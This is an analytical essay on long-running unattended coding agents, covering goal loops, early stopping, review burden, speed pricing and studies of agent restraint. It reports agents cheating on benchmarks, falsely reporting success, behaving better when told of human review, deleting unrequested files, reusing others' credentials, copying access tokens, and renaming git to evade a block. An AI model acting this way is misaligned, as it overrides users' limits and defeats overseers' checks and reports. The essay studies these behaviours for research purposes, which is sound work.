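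An agent may also hand over plainly unfinished work. An Anthropic engineer gave Claude a one-sentence request for a program for designing and playing simple video games. Working alone, Claude produced an app that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then added a planner agent, which expanded the request into a list of 16 features, and an evaluator agent, which clicked through the running app and sent faults back to be fixed. This version could run a playable game, though it cost over 20 times as much. Some of the extra money went on features the first version never attempted, so the comparison doesn't show what finishing the original job would have cost.

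Cursor turned its own research into a product in February 2026. According to *Introducing Long-running Agents*, ordinary agents lost track of large tasks or stopped partway through. In the new harness, the agent proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, and then several agents check one another's work against the plan. In Cursor's tests, these agents produced much larger pull requests than other agents did, and people merged them about as often. *Long-running Agents in Research Preview* adds that the results left fewer obvious follow-ups. Cursor published no figures with either claim.

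### A goal loop, step by step

Users had already found a simpler remedy: restarting the agent whenever it stopped. The best-known version is the Ralph loop, a short script popularized by the programmers Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson. It picks an unfinished task from a list, calls the agent, runs the tests, records the result in a file and starts again. Each call begins with an empty context window, so the agent relies on the files for information about earlier calls.

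OpenAI built the idea into Codex on 30 April 2026 with a command called /goal, which Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls the company's own version of the Ralph loop. Cursor added a command of the same name in August. Anthropic's version for Claude Code works like this:

1. The user types the command and a condition, for example that all the tests in one folder pass and no other test file changes, or that the agent stops after 20 turns. The condition also serves as the first instruction.
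2. The agent works through an ordinary turn. It reads code, edits it, runs the tests and stops when it judges that it has done enough.
3. The harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model.
4. The second model returns one of three verdicts, "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason.
5. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn and gives the agent the reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the loop.

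The second model judges only what appears in the conversation and can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic tells users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Even the 20-turn limit depends on this judgment, because the agent reports its progress and the second model decides whether the limit applies.

The other limits still apply inside the loop. Running out of credits clears the goal, while reaching a subscription limit only pauses it, and some sessions resume automatically when the allowance resets. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, the harness returns control to the user. If a background job holds up the goal for 30 minutes, the harness prompts the agent to check whether the job is stuck.

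Codex relies more on the working model to decide when to stop. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, the agent stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition. *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026), a reading of the source code, reports that the model can mark its goal complete but cannot pause or resume it. A token budget can also end the run. Anthropic uses a separate judge because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can easily see it's mediocre.

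In a goal loop, the user decides what counts as "good enough" instead of the model. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) presents this as the purpose of the command, and its example asks for a score of at least 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, within five tries. The agent is then a satisficer, because it stops when it meets the user's standard instead of seeking the highest possible score.

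A loop with a vague goal has no such standard. Trail of Bits found that an agent told to "find bugs" in a project kept running, reported bugs of no practical importance and wasted tokens. Lin also saw agents run for far too long. When the Anthropic engineer had Claude redesign web pages over 5 to 15 rounds, the designs generally improved, but the engineer regularly preferred a design from a middle round to the final one.

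### Impatience, ability or training

If outside software has to send an agent back to work, something other than a waiting user stopped it. Lin's comparison supports this. Both models worked on very long tasks with nobody waiting for each turn, and one still stopped earlier than the other. The difference must have come largely from the models, or from how well each suited Cursor's instructions.

Agents stop too soon partly because of weak ability. An agent that can't tell that its game is broken will hand it over no matter how much time it has. It may also misjudge how much room it has left. The Anthropic engineer describes "context anxiety", in which a model wraps up its work as it nears what it judges to be the limit of its context window. This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough, and the harness had to clear the conversation and start a new agent with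 written notes from the old one. The tendency was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped these restarts.

But Opus 4.5 is also the model that stopped early in Cursor's experiments. A tendency to stop as the context window fills therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless Cursor's setup happened to trigger it.

The other possible cause is training. If a developer penalized long attempts to spare users a wait, the agent may still stop early when nobody is waiting, so users' impatience could still be an indirect cause. Restarting the agent in a loop can overcome this habit, but that doesn't show where the habit came from. An effort to save tokens, or a shortage of long tasks in training, could have produced the same behavior.

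The loops therefore rule out a waiting user as the immediate cause, though one could still be an indirect cause. They also show that a developer can easily override the habit and make a model work longer without retraining it, by repeatedly asking whether it has finished.

Newer models may need less prompting. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic engineer no longer had to split the work into separate stages. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably but remained useful for harder ones. This improvement best fits the ability explanation, although better training for long tasks would produce much the same observable results.

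### The price of a question

A question can leave an unattended agent idle for hours, so its operator has a reason to discourage questions. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two database designs its user wants, and a wrong choice would mean two hours of rework. Guessing at random adds an hour of rework on average, so if the user is present, asking is well worth 30 seconds of their time. But if the user is asleep and won't answer for seven hours, guessing is faster even when the guess is wrong.

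That calculation includes only time. If the agent guesses wrong and deletes customer records or sends messages to the wrong people, two hours of rework won't undo the damage, and waiting until morning may be better.

A product's design can make waiting even more harmful. Mistral's agent pauses when it asks a question, and the session times out after three hours without a reply. The service then deletes the temporary machine along with any work that the agent hasn't saved to GitHub, and the user can't resume the session. So a user who misses a question at eleven in the evening could lose the night's work. Osmani describes an alternative in which the agent pauses with its full state intact, uses no computing power and resumes almost at once when a person answers, so the user loses only the time spent waiting.

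Permission prompts can also stall an agent. By default, setting a goal in Claude Code doesn't give the agent new permissions, so an agent in manual mode may stop the first time it tries to run the tests. Anthropic recommends combining the goal command, which removes the need for a new instruction after every turn, with auto mode, which removes the need for an approval before every action.

Operators have several ways to keep an agent from stopping to ask for input or approval. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes scheduled runs without approval prompts, for which the user has to explain everything in the instructions beforehand. One of Anthropic's sample prompts for such work includes an instruction not to stop until the agent has dealt with and replied to every bug report. OpenAI's template for a goal contains the words "without stopping until", followed by the desired result.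 Cursor instructs its cloud agents to act more independently.

The goal loop may suppress questions even without such an instruction. As Anthropic describes it, the harness starts a new turn whenever the condition isn't yet met. If an agent ended its turn by asking for advice, the harness would probably start another turn without providing an answer. If the agent used no tools for several turns, the loop would return control to the user.

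These settings and instructions don't measure how often an unattended agent guesses wrongly where it would otherwise have asked. But they do remove a check, because a question delays the agent but also gives the user a chance to notice a misunderstanding. Cursor warns that a slightly wrong assumption near the start can grow into a completely wrong solution by the end, and an overnight run leaves more time for that to happen.

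Companies have kept or replaced some of the checks. Cursor's long-running agents ask the user to approve their plan at the start, while the user is still there. Anthropic suggests that users plan complex tasks on their own computers before sending them to the cloud. Early planning should work well for letting the user choose an approach, which is the most common reason Claude stops in interactive sessions. It can't help with a problem that nobody could foresee, such as an undocumented use of the old database that the agent discovers after six hours.

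Other checks set limits on the agent instead of requiring approval for each action. By default, Anthropic's scheduled runs can change only branches that the agent has named as its own, and the user decides which repositories and outside services the agent can reach. According to OpenAI, Codex in its automatic mode works freely in the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. It always asks before taking an action that a connected tool labels as destructive. One of OpenAI's sample goals includes an instruction to stop if further progress would require a decision about the product or company policy.

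Mistral was slower to provide such controls. The features it planned to add after the launch on 28 May included approvals for sensitive actions and a way for the user to cancel a run.

### More work than people can review

The time people have for review limits how much unattended work is useful, though it doesn't stop an agent that is already running. In one of Lin's experiments, agents moved Cursor's codebase from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 in just over three weeks. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin says it still needed careful review. At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 changed lines an hour, one person would need more than eleven 40-hour weeks to read all the changes.

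Repetitive work can be much easier to check. The software company Asana used up to four agents to rewrite its old tests over two weeks, according to Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. One engineer looked at their progress twice a day and reviewed every change. The job had been pending for years, and Asana had estimated that a staffed team would need at least five more years to finish it.

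Trail of Bits used agents to filter findings before a person saw them. One engineer looked for bugs in the compiler for the Rust programming language by having a separate agent search for bugs related to each serious known bug. Two different models then had to agree that a finding was a real security problem, and a person checked it against earlier reports before submitting it. Rust's maintainers assumed that a whole team was behind the reports.

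Automated reviewers need checking too. The Anthropic engineer watched early versions of the evaluator find real faults, judge them unimportant and approve the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter, but it still missed bugs in less visible features.

Cursor's cloud agents now respond to some review feedback without a person. They watch the pull requests they have created, fix failed tests and deal with comments from other programs. The reviewer has to return to the conversation less often, and one person can start more runs. But another agent working overnight is of little use to someone who already has a week of unread changes.

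## Do agents show less restraint on long unwatched runs?

Agents overstep their instructions and cheat on long unwatched runs, but no study has shown that the length of the run or the lack of monitoring is the cause. The choice of model makes a much bigger difference than either. Agents that have many hours available tend to waste some of them or stop early, and there is little sign that they keep polishing their work until the last minute.

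### What agents do with the extra hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large software tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a copy of a chat service. Each task would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Every combination tried every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. The best combination passed in fewer than 30% of its runs.

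Runs that used more tokens did not do better. Within each task, the fifth of runs with the lowest token use passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the highest use passed 8.3%. An agent that solves a task can stop while one that is stuck keeps going, so this gap doesn't mean that extra work made the results worse. But some of the work was useless. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row, which anyone watching would have noticed. In every harness, 6% to 18% of tool use went to rereading the same files or making edits that changed nothing.

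Other agents left their time unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research runs in which the agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing power throughout. Both spent less than half of their model-use budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. In one run, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and then never changed course, although 110 hours remained. The paper suggests that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work at a different speed. Two runs are a small sample, but they fit the early stops that Cursor and Trail of Bits observed.

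A better harness may help agents make use of the time. People reportedly merged the larger pull requests from Cursor's long-running agents about as often as other pull requests, and Cursor says these agents also did more to find edge cases, fix similar problems elsewhere and write tests. I'd be careful about using merge rates to measure quality, because a reviewer may read a very large change less closely than a small one. Depending on the request, fixing similar problems elsewhere could be what the user wanted or could show a lack of restraint about scope.

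Cursor has published merge rates for ordinary cloud agents. In June 2026, people merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longest conversations. The share of conversations that end in merged code still rises, from about 22% to at least 47%, because long conversations produce a pull request much more often. Longer conversations also involve more supervision, so the falling merge rate isn't evidence that agents do worse when left alone.

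The harshest criticism of long runs is that they only look successful. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, calls this "silent failing", where an agent fails at one step, reports success, and builds the next step on the faulty work. He writes that a web browser and a C compiler from well-known experiments with Cursor's and Anthropic's agents did not work. He adds that mutation testing, which means inserting deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them, usually exposes such problems.

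Gorman gives no figures, but SWE-Marathon supports much of his complaint. Desai and colleagues traced 526 failed runs to the agent, and 524 of them showed signs of inadequate checking. Better tests might have revealed the fault before the agent submitted its work. Gorman goes too far when he doubts that this kind of technology will ever work reliably for long periods. Some runs passed strict hidden tests, and the newest models in the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, already have stronger successors.

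### Going beyond the request

Developers report that some recent models do more than the user asked. In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI describing the largest version, Sol, as sometimes "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". Many of the observations came from a simulation in which OpenAI took real chats with an older model and let the new one respond instead.

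*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects examples of overeagerness from three developers. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the version-control program git by giving the command a different name. Moonshot reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 when the model meets small problems or unclear requests, and suspects that training on long tasks causes it.

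Moonshot is so far only guessing, but if it is right, the length of a run may matter less than the kind of tasks the model trained on. A model that has learned to push through every obstacle on a ten-hour job might do the same on a two-minute one.

Lim and Neo also measured how common such behavior is. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one at a natural point, and had another model play the user for up to three more exchanges. Testing three models in three tempting situations gave 900 tests in total. On a scale from 1 to 10, average overreach was between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten tests got the lowest score. The situation mattered more than the model. Agents used a colleague's login details in only 1% to 6% of tests, but in another situation the rate of the behavior being tested reached 94%.

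In one situation, the agent needed to edit a locked file. When the project's instructions explicitly forbade getting around such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued. All these tests were short and included a simulated user who kept replying. They provide a low baseline for ordinary use that someone could compare with long unattended runs.

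*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a larger benchmark, comes closer to testing the effect of a present user. It gives agents harmless jobs that they can finish without exceeding their authority. In one job, the user asked for a tidy-up, and three of the four products tested deleted an old settings file. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that across the benchmark's 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, products that act freely, including Claude Code and Codex, took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

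That fits the idea that a user who is there to answer helps keep an agent within its task, although the products differ in many other ways. The wording of the request also had a large effect. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A user who won't be there to correct an agent overnight can still include that sentence in the request.

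### Cheating on long tasks

In 13.8% of SWE-Marathon's 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the grading program or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the agent submitted work that contained a clear cheat. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 of these submissions. The true rates may be higher, because the audit could find only cheating that left traces.

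In 200 runs per model, GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5% (one run). All three had hours to work and nobody watching, so those conditions can't be enough to make an agent cheat.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't give a clear estimate of its abilities. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's measure of how long a task the model can handle was 11.3 hours if shortcuts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. According to Transformer, METR considered none of its figures for the model robust. The gap between the two figures shows how much of the model's apparent skill at long tasks depended on shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, but not whether the model was more likely to cheat late in a run than early.

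That distinction matters because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. If the chance of cheating is p in each hour, the chance of at least one cheat in n hours is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a 1% chance of cheating in each hour, it will cheat in 1% of one-hour runs and 9.6% of ten-hour runs, even though it is just as restrained in the tenth hour as in the first. A real loss of restraint would raise the hourly chance. Published rates are usually calculated per run, so they can't show such a rise.

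Longer tasks also make cheating easier. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's results on tests it can see and on hidden tests of the same program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. An agent with a 100-point gap passes every visible test and no hidden one. According to the paper, this happens because the parts of a large program can interact in far more ways than the visible tests cover.

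*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to seven steps and also finds more cheating in longer chains. The rate jumps at five steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check itself. Both benchmarks therefore link cheating to weak checks as much as to length.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) comes closer to varying only the length of the run. Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than fifty, with no human correction, and the agents followed fewer of the rules. Compliance fell more for requirements the user had stated, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. But an agent that exceeds a budget after fifty steps may have forgotten it. Jiang and Tang attribute many of their smallest models' failures to forgetting, which wouldn't be a failure of restraint in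 the means an agent uses.

### Bad examples from other agents

Many long background jobs now use several agents, which can copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

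Vaid varied the agents' peers, not the length of their work, so the results don't show that agents get worse with time. They do suggest that a long job could go wrong because each round gives agents another chance to see a bad example. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after a planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

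Cheating can also carry over from one problem to the next in a long conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents without that history. If a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Clearing the context between jobs, as some harnesses already do for other reasons, might therefore prevent some cheating.

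An automated reviewer did not fully replace a person. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Rejection kept the bad code out, but the rejected cheats stayed visible in the shared record, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat there, nearly always one marked as rejected.

### The effect of expecting a human check

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether agents behave better when they expect a person to check their work. They wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Half of the runs included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change after the task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated, with 60 runs in each cell.

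| Model | No notice | Notice of human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

In the five models that Ozer and Nti originally planned to test, the notice reduced the odds of cheating by about 40%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. They added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash later. Some models seem to cheat less when they expect a check, and Kimi K3's response is too large to dismiss, but others don't react.

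The notice said there would be a later review, not that a person was watching live. Most background agents face such a review anyway, since somebody usually reads the pull request. An agent left alone may therefore still have whatever restraint comes from expecting a check, as long as it knows the check will happen.

A change to the instructions worked much better than the notice. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that they could leave the test failing and explain why. With these instructions, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. The agents seem to have cheated largely because the original instructions made passing every test the condition for acceptance.

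In the same study, cheating among GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek rose from 68% to 86% when the instructions described repeated failure and criticism. This kind of pressure may be more relevant to long runs, because an agent that works all night will probably fail many times, and those real failures might have a similar effect. Ozer and Nti found this pattern after the fact, so it needs to be replicated.

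### Do deadlines cause corner-cutting?

People in a hurry cut corners, and agents might too. If so, looser latency limits could make agents more restrained in the methods they use but less restrained in how much effort they spend.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant experiment. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent has to either leave the task unfinished or use the forbidden tool. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly forceful messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour.

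Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any such message and 46.4% under time pressure. In another version of the benchmark, the messages tell the agent that there is less and less oversight, until it is almost certain not to be caught. The table compares the results under both kinds of message with the starting rate.

| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | Less oversight |
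|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 79.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

The design can't establish that either deadlines or missing watchers have the large effects these results suggest. The time-pressure messages also mention worse consequences, greater urgency and *closer* monitoring, with checks as often as every second. The average rate was thus almost the same with closer monitoring as with weaker monitoring. The other four kinds of pressure, such as threats to the company's finances, gave averages between 43% and 49%. Being pushed to finish seems to matter more than the particular reason.

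Pressured runs are also longer. An agent gets up to 12 actions before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, for a maximum of 156. Using the forbidden tool even once counts as breaking the rule. GPT-4o broke the rule 4.7% of the time in the stage before the first message. Thirteen independent stages at that rate would give 47%, slightly more than the 44.4% that Sehwag and colleagues measured under time pressure. The stages aren't independent, though, because an agent that refuses once will probably refuse again. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives only 39%, about half the measured 80.2%, so repeated chances can't explain all of its violations.

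Many violations came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. But across all kinds of pressure, about 23% of the violations came after the first and mildest message, and a deadline six months away gives little reason to rush. There was no comparison run with twelve neutral reminders and no deadline.

Jiang and Tang's main experiment has a similar problem. They combined urgent requests with tasks that the agent often couldn't complete within the rules. In one, the user needs to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, a strict policy forbids air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. Under high pressure, the agent books a flight as an exception, but it refuses when the same conflict arises without urgent language. The comparison is clean, but it's a single example.

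Overall, GPT-4o kept 55% of the rules under high pressure, down from 71%, while its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 47%, down from 69%. Both models are now old. The high-pressure tasks also contained more conflicts between the goal and the rules, so the figures don't measure the effect of urgency alone.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) changed the actual time limit instead of the language. Three coding agents wrote tests for existing software with a limit of either 60 or 600 seconds. The longer limit let them finish and repair their work, and the share of tests that passed rose from 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python to over 91% in both. But the tests didn't become much more faithful to the software. Many still misrepresented its behavior, for example by using unrealistic stand-ins for parts of it.

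Deadlines also aren't necessary for cheating. In SWE-Marathon, nobody told the agents how much time they had, and they submitted cheats in one run out of ten. I think it's plausible that urgent language makes some agents less careful about rules and that dropping it would help a little, but there is no good estimate of how much.

### An experiment that varies only the wait

Usage data from companies can't fill this gap. People hand over larger jobs as agents improve, and those jobs are often harder. They also tend to choose stronger models for long runs, and a stronger model may be better at both honest work and finding loopholes. The data is also biased in the other direction, because users are more likely to leave an agent alone if it has behaved well before. Some small transgressions on unwatched runs will also go unreported because nobody is there to notice them.

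A good experiment would give the same model the same task, harness and token limit, and change only one sentence. For the search limiter, the programmer could write "I need this in five minutes" in some runs and "I need this by tomorrow morning" in others. No run would be cut off, so any difference would come from what the agent expected. A separate comparison would keep the deadline fixed and change whether the programmer follows along or is away until morning. In both comparisons, the agents would receive the same number of messages.

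The researchers could then measure effort by how much work the agent does after the tests first pass, scope by what it changes outside the search function, and means by whether it deletes tests or fakes results. Some versions of the task should include a test that no honest solution can pass, since cheating may otherwise be too rare to compare.

The experiment would be expensive for long tasks. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 10% to 15%, it would need about 680 runs in each group. The total of about 1,360 is slightly more than all the runs in SWE-Marathon, where a single long run can cost hundreds of dollars.

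Nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, though parts of it exist. Ozer and Nti varied only the notice of human review, but on small tasks. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) gave negotiating agents four to six minutes and varied only whether they could see the time left. The agents did better when they could see it, so they evidently didn't track time well on their own. An agent may therefore respond to a deadline only if reminders of it keep appearing in its context. *AgentTime* (2026) comes closest to testing effort, because it asks agents to work for a set time, sometimes several hours, and checks whether they do.

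Agents might also recognize the experiment as a test. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and a model that suspects a test may not believe that its user has gone to bed. Continuing real sessions, as Lim and Neo did, could help. Their judge rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and the agent voiced suspicion that the situation was artificial in only 5 of the 900 tests.

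## Is the demand for speed fading?

Demand for speed is fading for work that people can delegate without waiting for the result, but not for other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give large discounts to customers who accept a delay. They charge up to twice the standard price for faster answers, or up to six times for OpenAI's fastest service.

### Work that can wait

"Latency is a feature, not a bug" is the slogan of an episode of the programming podcast coreyja.fm. The host gives an agent a task, does something else for half an hour or two hours, then reviews the plan or pull request and hands over the next step. About 25 pull requests were waiting for the host's review, so a faster agent would only have made the queue longer. The host also considers fast service expensive and says a patient user can manage with normal-speed models, or even models that run on a home computer.

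People who keep several agents busy or schedule jobs overnight have just as little reason to pay for speed. Some would accept even slower service if it cost less. In *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked for a 25% discount on work that finishes within 16 hours, before the next workday starts, and 75% on work that could take many days. Sail Research charges less per token when customers give it more time to schedule the work, and recommends this option for running many background agents on very large tasks.

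### A return to speed

In October 2025, Pan and colleagues at Cognition predicted that "the pendulum will swing the other way soon", toward faster agents. They argued that companies had a marketing incentive to make agents slower, because agents that worked alone for 2 to 30 hours were making headlines. They based the prediction on how Cognition's customers behaved but published no data on this, and Cognition was launching a fast model at the time.

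Other companies have since invested heavily in speed. Later that month, Cursor released the first version of Composer, which generates tokens about four times as fast as models of similar ability. In *Building Cursor Composer*, Robinson (2025) compares slower coding agents to airplane Wi-Fi, which works but is frustrating. Users liked how fast an early prototype was but didn't find it capable enough for daily work. Robinson uses a stronger model to write the plan and Composer to carry it out.

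Willison found a similar trade-off in February 2026, when he tried an OpenAI coding model that was supposed to write 1,000 tokens a second. He thought its speed would help a programmer stay focused, but when he asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the regular model's was much better.

Faster chips can avoid this trade-off by running the same model at a higher speed. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as usual, at up to 750 tokens a second, on Cerebras chips. Among OpenAI's subscriptions for individuals, only the $500-a-month plan includes Ultrafast, according to *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. Using it also uses up the plan's allowance faster.

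Running agents in the cloud doesn't remove the need for speed either. Tembo, which sells cloud agents, writes all its code with them, including work that its programmers follow closely. Baldwin (2026), in *Goodbye Background Agents*, argues that cloud agents have to feel as fast as local ones, or programmers will go back to their own machines. The cloud machine should therefore start quickly, with the code and other software already in place.

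Even the coreyja.fm host wants quick exchanges for exploratory work, such as designing an interface or understanding an unfamiliar problem. The host works alongside the agent until the problem is clear, and only then hands it over. The same person may therefore need fast responses for one task and be able to wait on another later that day.

Voice agents have the least room for delay, because a caller can't turn to other work while waiting for a reply. OpenAI lists voice customer support among the uses of Ultrafast, since the agent may have to consult several systems without interrupting the conversation.

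Long runs and fast service have grown together since 2025, rather than one replacing the other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can work on a problem for days and also has a fast mode. That mode runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed, at which a five-day run would take two days.

### What the same job costs at each speed

Suppose a job has a model read 1 million tokens and write 100,000. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the job would cost $12. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same standard prices, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists its batch discount and fast-mode premium.

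The table's Google figures combine the price of Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December, listed in Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), with the discounts and premiums in a June copy of Google's documentation by Tech Dev Notes (2026). These discounts and premiums predate Gemini 4, so the Google figures are less certain.

| Service | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $6 | $6 | $3 |
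| Within 8 hours | $7.20 | – | – |
| Within 2 hours | $8.40 | – | – |
| Flexible, usually 1 to 15 minutes | – | – | $3 |
| Standard | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| Fast or priority | $24 | $24 | $10.50 to $12 |
| Ultrafast | $36, or $72 from March 2027 | – | – |

In a batch, the customer submits many separate requests at once, and OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* gives a target of 24 hours for the results. An OpenAI customer saves $3.60 on this job by accepting a two-hour delay, and only $2.40 more by waiting another 22 hours.

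The premiums can be converted into a price per minute saved. Assume that the standard service writes 50 tokens a second, that the whole run is spent writing tokens, and that the user waits until it finishes. The job takes 33 minutes. Fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, takes 13 minutes, so the customer pays $12 to save 20 minutes, or 60 cents a minute. That's a good deal for the user in the earlier report-writing example, whose waiting cost $1.50 a minute.

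If Ultrafast makes GPT-6.2 Astra 14 times as fast, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the job takes less than two and a half minutes. This saves another 11 minutes over fast mode for an extra $12, or about $1.10 a minute. From March the extra cost will be $48, or about $4.40 a minute. The same user should therefore buy Ultrafast in February and go back to fast mode in March.

These prices reflect more than customers' impatience. Google's flexible service is cheap partly because it uses spare capacity at off-peak times. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises more consistent speeds at busy times, with guaranteed minimums for large companies, so part of the premium pays for reliability. The prices don't show how many customers choose each speed, but they do show that the companies expect some customers to pay double for faster responses and others to accept slower ones at half price.

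### More work in the same wait

A faster agent can do more work in the same time, so it is not necessarily more restrained. At 50 tokens a second, an agent can generate 250 tokens, about a long paragraph, within Cognition's five-second flow window. At ten times that speed it can generate 2,500, and at Ultrafast's top speed 3,750. The limit on work therefore becomes much looser even if users are as impatient as before. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as "more useful work per second", and customers can use the extra speed to wait less, get more done, or both.

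In the report-writing example, the best time to stop was after about 13 minutes, because each minute cost $1.50 in waiting and $0.10 in computing. Suppose a new service is ten times as fast and charges three times as much for the same work. What used to be a minute of work now costs 15 cents in waiting and 30 cents in computing, or 45 cents in total. The best stopping point becomes

10 × ln(6/0.45) ≈ 26

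minutes of work at the old speed, which the new service completes in 2.6 minutes. The agent should do twice as much work, and the user waits only a fifth as long.

Discounts for slow service also encourage more work. When nobody is waiting and computing is half price, the best run in this example grows from 41 minutes to 48.

Faster chips loosen only the limits that depend on time, not SWE-grep's cap on search rounds or Composer 2's length penalty. A model that has learned to be brief may stay brief on a faster chip and finish sooner. OpenAI is also still reducing how much its models write. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and gives usage limits as the reason.

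The time spent running tools also limits how much faster an agent can finish. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that the service completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster, far less than the 14-fold increase in token speed. If the tokens did arrive 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time must have gone to work other than generating them, such as running tools. With the same increase in token speed, an agent that spends half its time running tests would finish less than twice as fast.

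Speed could weaken one check on scope and means, because a user who sees a mistake has less time to stop it. If it takes five seconds to notice a bad edit and press stop, an agent at Ultrafast speed could write another 3,750 tokens in that time, while a slower agent would write 250. Nobody can read that fast, so restraint in scope has to come from somewhere else, such as training. Early versions of Composer made too many edits, some unnecessary, and Robinson reports that with more training the model increasingly read the relevant code before changing it.

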